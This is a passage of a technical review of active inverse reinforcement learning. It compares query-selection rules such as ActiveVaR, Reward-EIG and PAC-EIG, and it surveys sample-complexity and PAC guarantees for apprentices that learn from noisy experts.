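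ActiveVaR can still ask for a demonstration in the wrong state, because the regret from a state includes losses from the apprentice's later mistakes. In a counterexample by Bajgar and colleagues, one action in state 1 gives +2 and the other −2, and both lead to state 2. In state 2, one action gives +10 and the other −10, and the episode ends. The learner knows these rewards but not which action gives which.

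Suppose γ = 0.9 and the apprentice picks one action in each state. A wrong choice in state 2 loses 20 points. A wrong choice in state 1 loses 4 points, and a later mistake in state 2 loses another 0.9 × 20 = 18. The 90th percentile of the regret is therefore 22 from state 1 and 20 from state 2, so under this rule the learner queries state 1. Bajgar and colleagues report scores of 11 and 10, which are the average regrets and rank the states in the same order.

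If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its expected regret is (11 + 10)/2 = 10.5. An error-free answer in state 1 would reduce this to 9.5, whereas one in state 2 would reduce it to 1. (Bajgar and colleagues give the initial regret as 6 + 10γ, but the terms in their own calculation add up to 6 + 5γ, which is 10.5.)

The problem disappears if the rule uses immediate regret, which gives scores of 4 and 20. It also disappears if the expert demonstrates a whole trajectory, because a trajectory from state 1 passes through state 2 and answers both questions. Bajgar and colleagues regard the counterexample as a conceptual objection and still consider ActiveVaR a strong rule.

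A second weakness comes from the percentile. If δ = 0.05 and the apprentice has a 4% chance of making a disastrous mistake in a state but is otherwise sure to act optimally there, that state's score is zero, however large the disaster.

### Action entropy

Policy entropy and ActiveVaR were designed for questions about single states. Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park proposed a rule for whole trajectories in 2023. It adds up the learner's uncertainty about the expert's next action over all the states that the expert is likely to visit:

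α(s₀) = E_τ[Σ_{s in τ} H(A | s, D)],

H(A | s, D) = −Σ_a p(a | s, D) log p(a | s, D).

Here τ is a trajectory from the starting state s₀, and p(a | s, D) is the expert's probability of taking action a, averaged over the posterior. The idea is to watch the expert where the learner cannot predict the expert's action.

The expert can also be unpredictable because it acts at random, however much the learner knows. It does this in the gridworld's jail, where the action entropy has its highest possible value of 2.3 bits. A trajectory that starts there collects this score at every step, so the rule selects the jail for the next demonstration. That demonstration leaves the posterior unchanged, so the rule selects the jail again. Bajgar and colleagues found that a learner using this rule queried the jail forever and learned nothing useful.

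Policy entropy does not have this problem because it measures uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities, and in the jail the learner knows that each is exactly 0.2.

Less extreme ties can also lead the action-entropy rule to choose a poor query. If three actions are tied for best and the others are much worse, the entropy is about 1.6 bits. If the learner does not know which of two plausible actions is better, the entropy is at most 1 bit. The rule would choose the state with the three-way tie, although the learner may already know everything it needs there. If the learner is also allowed to query terminal states, where actions have no effect, the single-state version of the rule always chooses a terminal state.

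### Reward-EIG

The entropy of the expert's next action A has two parts:

H(A) = I(A; r) + E_r[H(A | r)].

The first part is the expected information gain (EIG) about the reward from seeing the action. The second part is the randomness that would remain even if the learner knew the reward r. In the jail, all 2.3 bits belong to the second part.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using only the information about the reward. In their later paper on PAC guarantees they named the rule Reward-EIG. For a trajectory τ, the score is

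α(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀, D) = E_r[E_τ[log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀, D)]].

The outer average is over rewards drawn from the posterior, and the inner one is over the trajectories that an expert with reward r would produce. The score uses the ratio of a trajectory's probability under r to its average probability under all the rewards. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is also the factor by which observing the trajectory would change the probability of r. The learner can therefore calculate the expected information without computing a new posterior for each possible answer.

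Take the two-action example, in which action 1 is better or worse by 1 point with equal probability and β = 2. The learner initially gives each action a 50% chance of being the expert's choice. If action 1 is better, the expert takes it with probability 0.881, which contributes log₂(0.881/0.5) = 0.82 bits. With probability 0.119, the expert takes action 2 instead, which contributes log₂(0.119/0.5) = −2.07 bits. The average is

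0.881 × 0.82 − 0.119 × 2.07 = 0.47 bits.

The result is the same if action 2 is better, so one query is worth 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits of action entropy are due to the expert's mistakes. After the learner has seen action 1 once, a second query is worth only 0.21 bits.

In a larger problem, the learner cannot list every reward and trajectory, so it estimates the score by simulation:

1. Draw a set of rewards from the posterior.
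2. For each reward, simulate several trajectories of a Boltzmann-rational expert from the candidate starting state.
3. Multiply the action probabilities along each trajectory to get its probability under the reward that produced it. The transition probabilities cancel out of the ratio.
4. Calculate the trajectory's probability under every other sampled reward as well, and take the average over the whole sample.
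5. Average the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities over all the simulated trajectories.

The learner has to repeat this for every possible starting state. Bajgar and colleagues save time with Bayesian optimisation. They first simulate a few trajectories from each state to get a rough estimate of its score and a standard deviation for the error. They then run the remaining simulations one at a time, each from the state whose estimate plus three standard deviations is highest, so clearly uninformative states receive few of them. Plain simulation needed about twice as much computation to do as well.

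Reward-EIG is suited to learning the reward itself. When the goal is a good apprentice, it can waste queries. For example, after the expert has already walked around the mud, it can spend more queries on finding out whether the mud's reward is −30 or −90. For that goal, Bajgar and colleagues propose PAC-EIG, which measures information about the apprentice's immediate regret.

The table compares the four rules in five cases. Each case has a single state with two available actions, and the episode ends after one is taken. The expert has β = 2 and answers with one action. Entropies and information gains are in bits, and ActiveVaR, computed with δ = 0.05, is in points of regret.

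| What the learner knows | Policy entropy, ten buckets | ActiveVaR | Action entropy | Reward-EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 is better or worse by 1 point, equally likely | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| The actions are equal (82%), or either is better by 1 point (9% each) | 0.86 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Action 1 is better by 0.2 or 0.8 points, equally likely | 1.00 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Action 1 is better by 0.1 or 3 points, equally likely | 1.00 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
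| The actions are exactly equal | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A query can improve the apprentice only in the first two cases. One answer reduces its expected regret from 0.5 to 0.12 points in the first case and from 0.09 to 0.02 in the second. ActiveVaR is the only rule that scores both above the other three cases, but it does not show that the first is more urgent. Reward-EIG correctly ranks the first case highest, but it ranks the fourth above the second because a gap of 0.1 points and a gap of 3 points lead to very different behaviour, even though the better action is the same.

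### Single actions or whole trajectories

The kind of question matters as well as the state. An answer can't carry more information than its entropy, which gives a rough ceiling for each kind. A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit, a choice among five actions at most 2.3 bits, and five such choices in a row at most 11.6 bits. The actual amount is usually much lower because the learner can partly predict the answer and the expert makes mistakes.

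A trajectory gives the learner at least as much information as its first action alone, and it can be easier to provide. Someone teaching a self-driving car would probably rather drive in a simulator for a few minutes than label the correct action in a long series of unrelated snapshots. Cui and Niekum (2018) also point out in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* that people are not used to judging the best action without context.

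A learner that asks for single actions can choose every state it asks about, whereas a trajectory spends many of its steps in states about which the learner has nothing left to learn. In Bajgar and colleagues' workshop experiments, trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and one trajectory was worth more than one single-action answer but less than 8.8 of them. The better choice therefore depends on how much effort each kind of query takes. In the gridworld with mud, water and lava, trajectories had little advantage even over the same number of single actions, because almost all the information came from one decision at one of a few cells.

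### Critiques, comparisons and advice

Some tasks are easier to judge than to perform. Cui and Niekum's method, ARC, shows the person a trajectory and asks them to divide it into good and bad segments. A few marks label many actions at once. The person does not have to be present or know how to control the robot, so a robot that runs into trouble could send its trajectory to a remote call centre.

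To choose a trajectory, ARC samples rewards from the posterior and plans the optimal behaviour for each. Each candidate therefore has a consistent purpose, whereas a trajectory built one informative action at a time might move back and forth in a way that people find hard to judge. For each action in a candidate, ARC computes how far a "good" label and a "bad" label would shift the posterior, and averages the two shifts, weighted by how likely each label is. It then sums these averages over the trajectory, giving later steps less weight.

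ARC's model of the labels is questionable when several actions are equally good. It uses the Boltzmann probability of an action as the probability that the person will call it good. In the jail, where all five actions are optimal, the model implies that the person will call any given action bad 80% of the time. The learner could therefore misread a person who sensibly approves of every action.

ARC is also slow because it has to sample new posteriors for the possible labels. Brown and colleagues applied ActiveVaR to critiques by showing the person what the apprentice would do from the riskiest state. In an 8-by-8 gridworld, this took 0.01 seconds per query, compared with 866 seconds for ARC. ARC learned more from each critique, so it may still suit cases where the person's time is scarce and computing time is plentiful.

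The learner can ask an even simpler question by having the person say which of two trajectories they prefer. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed this approach for autonomous driving. Their learner constructs the pair of trajectories whose comparison will remove the most weight from the remaining candidate rewards. They argue that people often find it hard to demonstrate what they want, for instance when a robot arm has many joints or a car must make an aggressive manoeuvre. People also find it hard to rate a trajectory numerically.

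Each comparison is easy to answer but gives the learner at most 1 bit of information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) point out that good demonstrations are hard to obtain and that binary preferences are a very inefficient way to learn a complicated reward, so they combine the two.

In active inverse reward design, which Sören Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2018, the learner asks a designer to choose between candidate reward functions. It treats the choice as evidence about the true reward, not as the true reward itself, because a function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment may fail elsewhere. These questions suit an engineer who can compare reward functions, but probably not someone who just wants to teach a robot to set the table.

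An answer can also cover many states at once. In *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Odom and Natarajan (2016) group similar states into clusters, and the agent asks for advice about the most uncertain cluster. A state's uncertainty is a weighted sum of the uncertainty in its demonstrations and the uncertainty in the policy learned there, and a cluster's score is the average over its states. For example, the agent might ask what to do at yellow lights in general rather than at one particular junction. The expert might reply that braking is preferred and accelerating should be avoided, without specifying whether to turn the wheel.

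In their example, a demonstrator makes the same mistake in three neighbouring cells of a gridworld, and one piece of advice corrects all three. Larger clusters of states give more information per answer, but they are more likely to include states that need different actions, in which case the expert's advice will be wrong for some of them.

### Choosing the kind of question

A learner can also decide which kind of question to ask. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) describes demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no ratings as choices from a set of options, so its algorithm can calculate the information gain of each on one scale. In three simulated tasks, the algorithm asked for a demonstration first and then mostly for comparisons. In a fourth, where demonstrations were not available, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 queries, then for comparisons.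 When every query had to start from the same state, demonstrations soon added little information because each one closely resembled the last.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also took effort into account. They assigned illustrative costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no rating, and the algorithm then asked more yes-or-no questions. The algorithm divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so it prefers a demonstration to a yes-or-no rating if the demonstration provides only 1.9 times as much information, although it costs four times as much. A simulated teacher answered all the questions.

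EIG averages over all possible answers, while some other methods assume the most or least informative one. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a baseline for robots that compares asking about preferences with requesting a skill demonstration. It assumes each request will get the most informative answer and takes the cost of each into account. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead chooses the feedback with the largest information gain in the worst case. This rule is more cautious, but it may reject a question that is usually very informative because one unlikely answer would reveal nothing.

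*MAVRL* (2026) combines several kinds of feedback in one Bayesian posterior and finds that each kind leaves a different pattern of uncertainty about the reward. A learner could use these patterns to decide what feedback to ask for next, but MAVRL does not yet do this, and its experiments use only simulated feedback.

Information gain also leaves out how people experience the questions. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that richer feedback speeds up learning but takes more mental effort to give, and describes an earlier criterion that favours questions people can answer confidently. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) warns that the questions most useful to a robot can look arbitrary or misleading to a person, who may then misjudge what the robot has learned.

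If a person does not account for some feature of a task when demonstrating it, the robot cannot tell whether the person does not care about the feature or overlooked it. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) names such features in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons of trajectories for the same purpose. Participants rated the physical demand of these comparisons at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for demonstrations in which they moved the robot's arm by hand, and there was no evidence that the comparisons required more mental effort.

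In a study with twelve participants, explanations also led to better rewards after ten questions. Some participants found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what it was unsure about. Others felt constrained by having to focus on one feature, and one participant did not know how much weight to give that feature relative to the others.

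## What did earlier work guarantee about the apprentice, and under which assumptions?

A good query rule saves the expert's time, but a designer needs a guarantee to know when the apprentice is good enough to use. Results called "PAC" can guarantee quite different things.

Some guarantees take the probability over the random sample of demonstrations. These hold whatever the true reward is, but they can fail on an unlucky sample. Others take the probability over the learner's posterior distribution on rewards, so they apply to the demonstrations the learner actually has but depend on the prior.

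The tolerance ε may apply to the regret, to the apprentice's shortfall relative to the expert, or to the error in the inferred reward. Regret and shortfall differ when the expert makes mistakes. In the two-action example with β = 2, the expert takes the worse action 12% of the time and loses 0.12 points on average. An apprentice that matches this expert has no shortfall, but its regret is 0.12. Results also differ in whether they assume the expert is perfect, noisy in a specified way, or free to follow any policy.

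### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng allow the expert to follow any policy, good or bad, but they make the strong assumption that the reward has the form R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k known features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and w is a list of unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. In a gridworld, the features could indicate whether a cell is mud, water, lava, ordinary ground or the goal.

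The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)].

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are discounted counts of how often it meets each feature. Two policies with the same counts have the same return under every w, so an apprentice that matches the expert's counts also matches the expert's return, without needing to know the reward. In the mud example, an expert who walks around the mud has a count of 3.44 for ordinary cells, 0.66 for the goal and 0 for mud. An apprentice with the same counts has a return of 62.2, whether m is −30 or −90.

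An approximate match is good enough. If the apprentice crosses the mud on one trip in ten, its mud count is 0.09, and even with m at −100 its return is only 7.2 points below the expert's. In general,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖,

where μ_E contains the expert's feature expectations and the last step holds because the length of w is at most 1. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a matching policy as follows:

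1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 infers a reward only to find where the apprentice still falls short. When the algorithm stops, no admissible weights give the expert an advantage of more than ε over every policy on the list. The apprentice then picks a policy from the list at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring its average counts as close as possible to the expert's.

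In practice, the learner has to estimate μ_E by averaging over m demonstrated trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of bounded quantities is far from its expected value. Abbeel and Ng apply it to each of the k features and add up the chances of failure. They conclude that the apprentice's return is within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

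Their own gridworld of 128 by 128 cells had 64 features and γ = 0.99, so no return could exceed 100. For ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 12,800 × 7.85, or about 100,000 trajectories, and halving ε would quadruple the number. In the experiment, a few trajectories were enough. The formula overestimates the number needed by too much to be useful for planning a study, but it shows that this number depends on the number of features and not on the 16,384 cells. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the apprentice's possible shortfall grows in proportion to the largest difference between the true reward and the weighted sum.

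### Apprenticeship learning as a game

An apprentice that matches a bad expert will be bad too. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), replaced matching with a two-player game. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst relative to the expert. The value of the game is

v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

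The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad, though not how important it is.

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* would be the same if the opponent revealed the weights first. The apprentice could then reply with the optimal policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's.

Sometimes v* is positive. For example, suppose a driver scores 5 for speed and 5 for safety, and another policy scores 6 and 7. Any weighted average of the two scores is at least 1 point higher for the other policy, so the apprentice should prefer it even without knowing the weights. This reasoning fails if the designer is wrong about whether a feature is good or bad. Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver tried to hit other cars, so a learner that treated safety as good would do the opposite of what the driver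 wanted.

To play the game, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which this policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. The apprentice is an even mixture of all the resulting policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, its return is at least the expert's return plus v* − ε. If planning is exact and the trajectories are long enough, this guarantee requires 18/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) trajectories, or about 14,000 in the gridworld above. The factor k drops out because a weighted average of the errors in k features cannot exceed the largest of them. Syed and Schapire believe it also drops out for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

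The algorithm can also run without an expert if μ_E is set to zero, in which case it finds the policy with the best worst-case return. It does not bound regret in either case. For example, if v* is zero, an apprentice that performs only as well as a poor expert satisfies the guarantee.

### What a perfect expert reveals

Most of the theory on how many queries an active learner needs assumes a perfect expert, which makes the apprentice's task much easier. If the expert always takes an optimal action, a single query at a state reveals an action the apprentice can copy at no loss. In a gridworld of 36 cells, 36 single-action queries, one in each cell, would bring the regret to zero.

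A single answer from a Boltzmann-rational expert can mislead the learner. In the two-action example, where the actions differ by 1 point, two matching answers made the learner 98% sure. If the actions differ by 0.1 points, the expert chooses the better one only 55% of the time, and the learner needs about 136 answers on average to become 95% sure.

A theorem is needed even when the expert is perfect, because in most of this work the learner knows neither the reward nor the dynamics. It can see which action the expert prefers, but it cannot tell which rewards would make that action optimal until it knows where the actions lead. The usual goal is to recover the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal.

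In 2021 Alberto Metelli and colleagues proposed TRAVEL, an algorithm for this problem that aims to use the reward in a different, known environment. It requires a generative model, a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) removed this requirement. Its learner, AceIRL, must reach a state before it can observe anything there. It repeatedly plans a route through the states and actions where more data would most reduce its uncertainty, ignoring behaviour that is very unlikely to be optimal.

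Lindner and colleagues' PAC criterion has two parts. First, for every feasible reward, the recovered set must contain a reward whose optimal policies are within ε of the best under that feasible reward. Second, for every recovered reward, there must be a feasible reward under which the recovered reward's optimal policies are within ε of the best. Taken literally, the second part always holds, because a reward of zero everywhere is feasible and gives every policy the same value. The criterion therefore guarantees that the recovered set contains good rewards, but not that a reward picked from it will produce a good apprentice.

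AceIRL meets the criterion with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of samples of order

H⁵ R² S A / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode, R the largest reward, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies this number by 32. A second bound can be smaller when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others.

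Lindner and colleagues also measured regret directly in a simulated world with four paths, one of which led to a reward. AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to bring the regret below 40% of its maximum, and random exploration needed 17,800. Uniform sampling with a generative model needed only 1,900, so having to walk to each state greatly increased the number of samples required. A simpler version of AceIRL that headed for the most uncertain states needed 24,200, more than random exploration.

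Lower bounds show how many samples are unavoidable. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first one, for a learner that knows the optimal policy and estimates the dynamics from trajectories. They constructed a large family of problems with n states and two actions. Action 1 is optimal in every state and has the same effects in every problem, while the effects of action 2 differ slightly between problems. Each problem has a reward that makes action 1 optimal in that problem but in no other, so the learner must identify the problem to find a suitable reward. Each sample carries little information about which problem it is, and Fano's inequality then implies that the learner needs at least on the order of n log n samples.

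*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by the same pair, had already shown that n² log(nk) samples are enough for a problem with n states and k actions. With 36 states and 5 actions, and leaving out constants, the two formulas give 129 and about 6,700, which is a wide gap. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) closed the gap up to logarithmic factors for the whole feasible set. It showed that, with a generative model, any method needs a number of samples of order H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε², and that sampling every state-action pair equally often achieves this. This result and AceIRL's use different criteria, so their formulas are not directly comparable.

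### Asking for actions without inferring a reward

An active learner can also copy the expert's policy without inferring a reward. In *Active Imitation Learning*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) showed how to do this with any standard active learning algorithm for classification, by treating the expert's action in each state as that state's label. They assumed a deterministic expert and a simulator of the environment, and measured regret against the expert.

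It is difficult to find suitable states to ask the expert about. A standard active learner selects its questions from a large pool of typical examples. Here the typical examples are states that the expert visits, and collecting them would require the expert to act, which is the effort the method should save. Asking about arbitrary states wastes questions on situations where the expert's choice doesn't matter, such as when a bicycle is already falling and nothing can prevent the crash.

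Judah and colleagues train a separate policy for each time step. The learner first queries the expert about possible starting states. It then simulates its own policy for one step, queries the expert about the states it reaches, and repeats this until the end of the episode. If each policy disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction ε of these states, the chance of any disagreement during T steps is at most εT. When the reward per step is between 0 and 1, disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most T, so the regret is at most εT². Their algorithm RAIL, which uses a single policy at every step, has a weaker bound of εT³.

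In favourable problems, RAIL needs exponentially fewer queries than passive imitation. To reach a regret of ε, it needs on the order of T log(T³/ε) queries, compared with T³/ε for passive imitation. With T = 10 and a regret of 1 point, that is about 70 queries compared with 1,000, ignoring constants. In unfavourable problems, RAIL can need up to T times as many queries as passive imitation.

### Binary search with noisy answers

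Melo and Lopes kept the reward and allowed the expert to make mistakes. Their learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards, each implying one best action in every state. It usually asks about the state where the candidates, weighted by their current probabilities, disagree most about the best action. If one action is clearly favoured in every state, it may instead ask about one of two neighbouring states whose favoured actions differ. An answer makes the candidates that predicted a different action less probable but does not eliminate them, so the learner can recover from a wrong answer.

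With N candidates, the probability that the learner has the wrong policy after t queries is at most N(1 − λ)^t. The learner therefore finds the right policy with probability at least 1 − δ if

t ≥ (1/λ) ln(N/δ).

The rate λ is at most 1/4. It is higher when the available questions divide the candidates more evenly and when the expert makes fewer mistakes. Suppose there are two actions, the expert errs 10% of the time, the learner assumes an error rate of 15%, and some questions always divide the candidates well. Then λ is 0.069, and with δ = 0.05, 145 queries are enough for 1,000 candidates and 245 are enough for a million.

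The theorem thus covers noisy answers if the learner overestimates the error rate, each state has a single best action, and all the wrong actions in a state are equally likely. A Boltzmann-rational expert with more than two actions usually violates the last condition, because it makes small mistakes more often than large ones. The states must also form a connected network in which at most one candidate changes its recommended action between neighbours. Melo and Lopes acknowledge that this network condition fails if the rewards can justify every possible policy. The learner could then infer nothing about other states from an answer in one state, and would have to ask about all of them.

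The theorem also bounds the chance of identifying the wrong policy, not the regret. If two actions differ by 0.1 points in some state and β = 2, the expert picks the worse one 45% of the time. By the same formula, a learner that assumes an error rate of 47.5% would need about 8,000 queries, mostly to choose between two actions of nearly equal value.

Bajgar and colleagues say that PAC-EIG, their query rule for reliable apprentices, has the first theoretical guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. As stated, the claim is too broad, because Melo and Lopes proved such a guarantee twelve years earlier, in a theorem that Bajgar and colleagues do not discuss. A narrower claim is defensible, that PAC-EIG has the first PAC guarantee on the regret of an apprentice that learns actively from a Boltzmann-rational expert.

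### Certifying a policy from the posterior

A designer who already has some demonstrations may care more about whether the current apprentice is safe to use than about how many demonstrations would be enough in theory. Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum addressed this concern in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Like ActiveVaR, their method estimates a high percentile of the policy's regret over rewards sampled from the posterior, but it also accounts for the error from using a finite sample.

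The bound involves two probabilities: the share of the posterior that it covers, say 95%, and the confidence that a finite sample has not missed the bad cases. With 59 independent draws, the probability that at least one exceeds the true 95th percentile is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. If the largest regret among them is 3 points, the designer can be 95% confident that the posterior probability of a regret of 3 points or less is at least 95%. MCMC samples are not independent, so in practice the designer needs more of them.

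This certificate works for any policy, however the designer obtained it, and Brown and Niekum found that it took several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. But it relies on the prior and on the assumed model of the expert. It also gives no limit on the number of queries, since a computed bound of 40 points might still be 40 after ten more demonstrations. ActiveVaR chooses queries by this percentile, but that does not provide a limit either.

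### Faster rates for noisy experts

The theory of passive learning from noisy experts has improved. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness in its actions. This expert is the same as a Boltzmann-rational one when there is only one decision to make. In longer tasks the two differ somewhat, because the entropy-regularised expert also values being able to act randomly later.

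Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's learner assumes a reward with d known features and finds the weights that make the expert's observed behaviour least suboptimal, with the bonus included. Unless the weights reach the limit on their size, the resulting policy matches the average feature counts in the demonstrations, as Abbeel and Ng's does. Earlier bounds for IRL shrank as 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the apprentice's shrinks as 1/n, as does the squared error in the weights.

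The improvement arises because the learner's objective is approximately quadratic near the best weights, so a small shift in the weights worsens it only in proportion to the square of the shift. The sampling error in the feature counts shrinks as 1/√n and shifts the estimated weights proportionally, so the resulting loss shrinks as 1/n. In the two-action example, the expected KL divergence after n observed choices is about 1/(2n), or 0.005 for 100 choices.

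When the KL divergence shrinks as 1/n with the number of demonstrations n, the resulting limit on the difference in expected return shrinks only as 1/√n. By a standard inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 limits this difference to a tenth of the range of possible returns. Making that limit ten times smaller requires a KL divergence a hundred times smaller, and therefore a hundred times as many demonstrations.

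The theorem requires that there are enough demonstrations and that the expert's behaviour can identify the weights. The reward need not be an exact weighted sum of the features, but if it is not, the apprentice approaches only the best approximation that the features allow. When the reward model is correct and the dynamics are deterministic, no method can make the squared error in the weights fall faster than d/n, and this lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. With random dynamics, the two bounds can differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could remove this difference, but the resulting optimisation problem may be intractable.

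*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends fast rates to a learner that does not know the dynamics and practises in the environment. After N demonstrations and K practice episodes, the learner's error is of order 1/N + 1/K, even if the expert acts randomly. This error includes penalties on the reward and on departures from a reference policy, so it is not ordinary regret. The paper also compares published results on ordinary performance. To come within ε of the expert, behavioural cloning with a general class of policies needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations if the expert is deterministic (100 for ε = 0.01), but 1/ε² in the worst case if it is not (10,000).

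Both 2026 results assume that the expert's trajectories are independent and start wherever the task normally starts. The results do not cover a learner that chooses the starting state of each demonstration based on the previous ones.

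## How does PAC-EIG obtain a guarantee from a noisy expert?

PAC-EIG scores a query by how much information the expert's answer is expected to give the learner about the apprentice's mistakes. The PAC condition limits the apprentice's regret, but regret can fail as a measure of those mistakes, as an example from Bajgar and colleagues shows. In some state, action 0 has a return of 0. Actions 1 and 2 have returns of +50 and −100, but the learner does not know which is which and considers both orders equally likely. Each is worth −25 on average, so the apprentice takes action 0, and its regret is 50 in either case. Since the learner is already certain of the regret, no answer can add information about it, and the query scores zero. Yet a single answer from a fairly reliable expert would show the apprentice which action returns +50.

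The remedy is to compare the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. If π^A(s) is the apprentice's action in state s, its immediate regret relative to action a is

R*(s,a) = max{0, Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,π^A(s))}.

In the example, this regret is 50 relative to one of the two risky actions and 0 relative to the other. The learner does not know which action has which regret, so an answer from an expert with β = 2 gives almost exactly 1 bit of information. The two regrets must be kept separate because the larger is again certain to be 50, so an answer would give no information about it.

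### Three labels for each alternative

An exact regret can take infinitely many values, so PAC-EIG replaces it with one of three labels for the apprentice's action:

- "correct" if R*(s,a) = 0, which means that a is no better than the apprentice's action;
- "approximately correct" if R*(s,a) is above 0 but at most (1 − γ)ε;
- "not approximately correct" if R*(s,a) is above (1 − γ)ε.

In the experiments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.01 points. The factor 1 − γ accounts for repeated mistakes. If an apprentice loses 0.01 points at every step forever, its total discounted loss is 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 points.

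If E stands for the labels of all states and alternatives, the score of a starting state s₀ is

α(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D),

the expected information about the labels from seeing the expert's trajectory τ. In the mud example, once the apprentice knows that it should walk around, the label for crossing is "correct" whether the mud's reward is −30 or −90. Another answer from that cell therefore scores zero.

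The five single-state cases used earlier to compare the query rules show the same effect. With β = 2 and ε = 0.5, PAC-EIG gives 0.47 bits to the case in which action 1 is equally likely to be 1 point better or 1 point worse. It gives 0.05 bits to the case in which the actions are probably equal but either could be 1 point better. The other three cases score zero. PAC-EIG thus ranks the cases in order of actual benefit to the apprentice, which none of the four older rules did.

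The middle label separates rewards just below the threshold from the other acceptable ones. The expert acts almost exactly the same under these borderline rewards as under rewards just above the threshold, so the proof below relies on this separation, even though two labels, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", would seem enough to check the PAC condition. More than three labels would describe the regret more finely, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable for whole trajectories.

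### Estimating the score

The learner estimates the score by the same kind of simulation as for Reward-EIG, but it also works out all the labels under each posterior sample and groups samples that have identical labels. It then compares each simulated trajectory's average probability over all the samples with its probability given the group containing the sample that generated it. For Reward-EIG, the learner uses the probability given that sample's reward instead.

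Grouping the samples by their labels is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. A gridworld with 36 cells and 5 actions has 144 labels for any one apprentice policy, so there are up to 3¹⁴⁴ combinations. With a few hundred samples, almost every sample could end up in its own group. Knowing the group would then amount to knowing the sampled reward, and the estimate would be the same as Reward-EIG's. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using only the labels of states on or near the trajectory, since distant states have little bearing on what the expert does there. Leaving labels out can only lower the true information, so the restricted score is a lower bound. For a single-action query, the learner could use only the queried cell's four labels, which have at most 81 combinations.

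For whole trajectories, the recommended formula also contains an approximation, because it averages the expert's action probabilities within a group at each step and then multiplies the averages. Suppose a group contains two equally likely rewards, and the expert takes some action with probability 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other. The true probability of seeing that action on both of two visits is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, but the formula gives 0.7² = 0.49. Single-action queries avoid this error.

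### Weighting states by how often the apprentice visits them

A mistake costs nothing in a state that the apprentice never reaches. The exact relation is

regret = Σ_s ν(s) R*(s),

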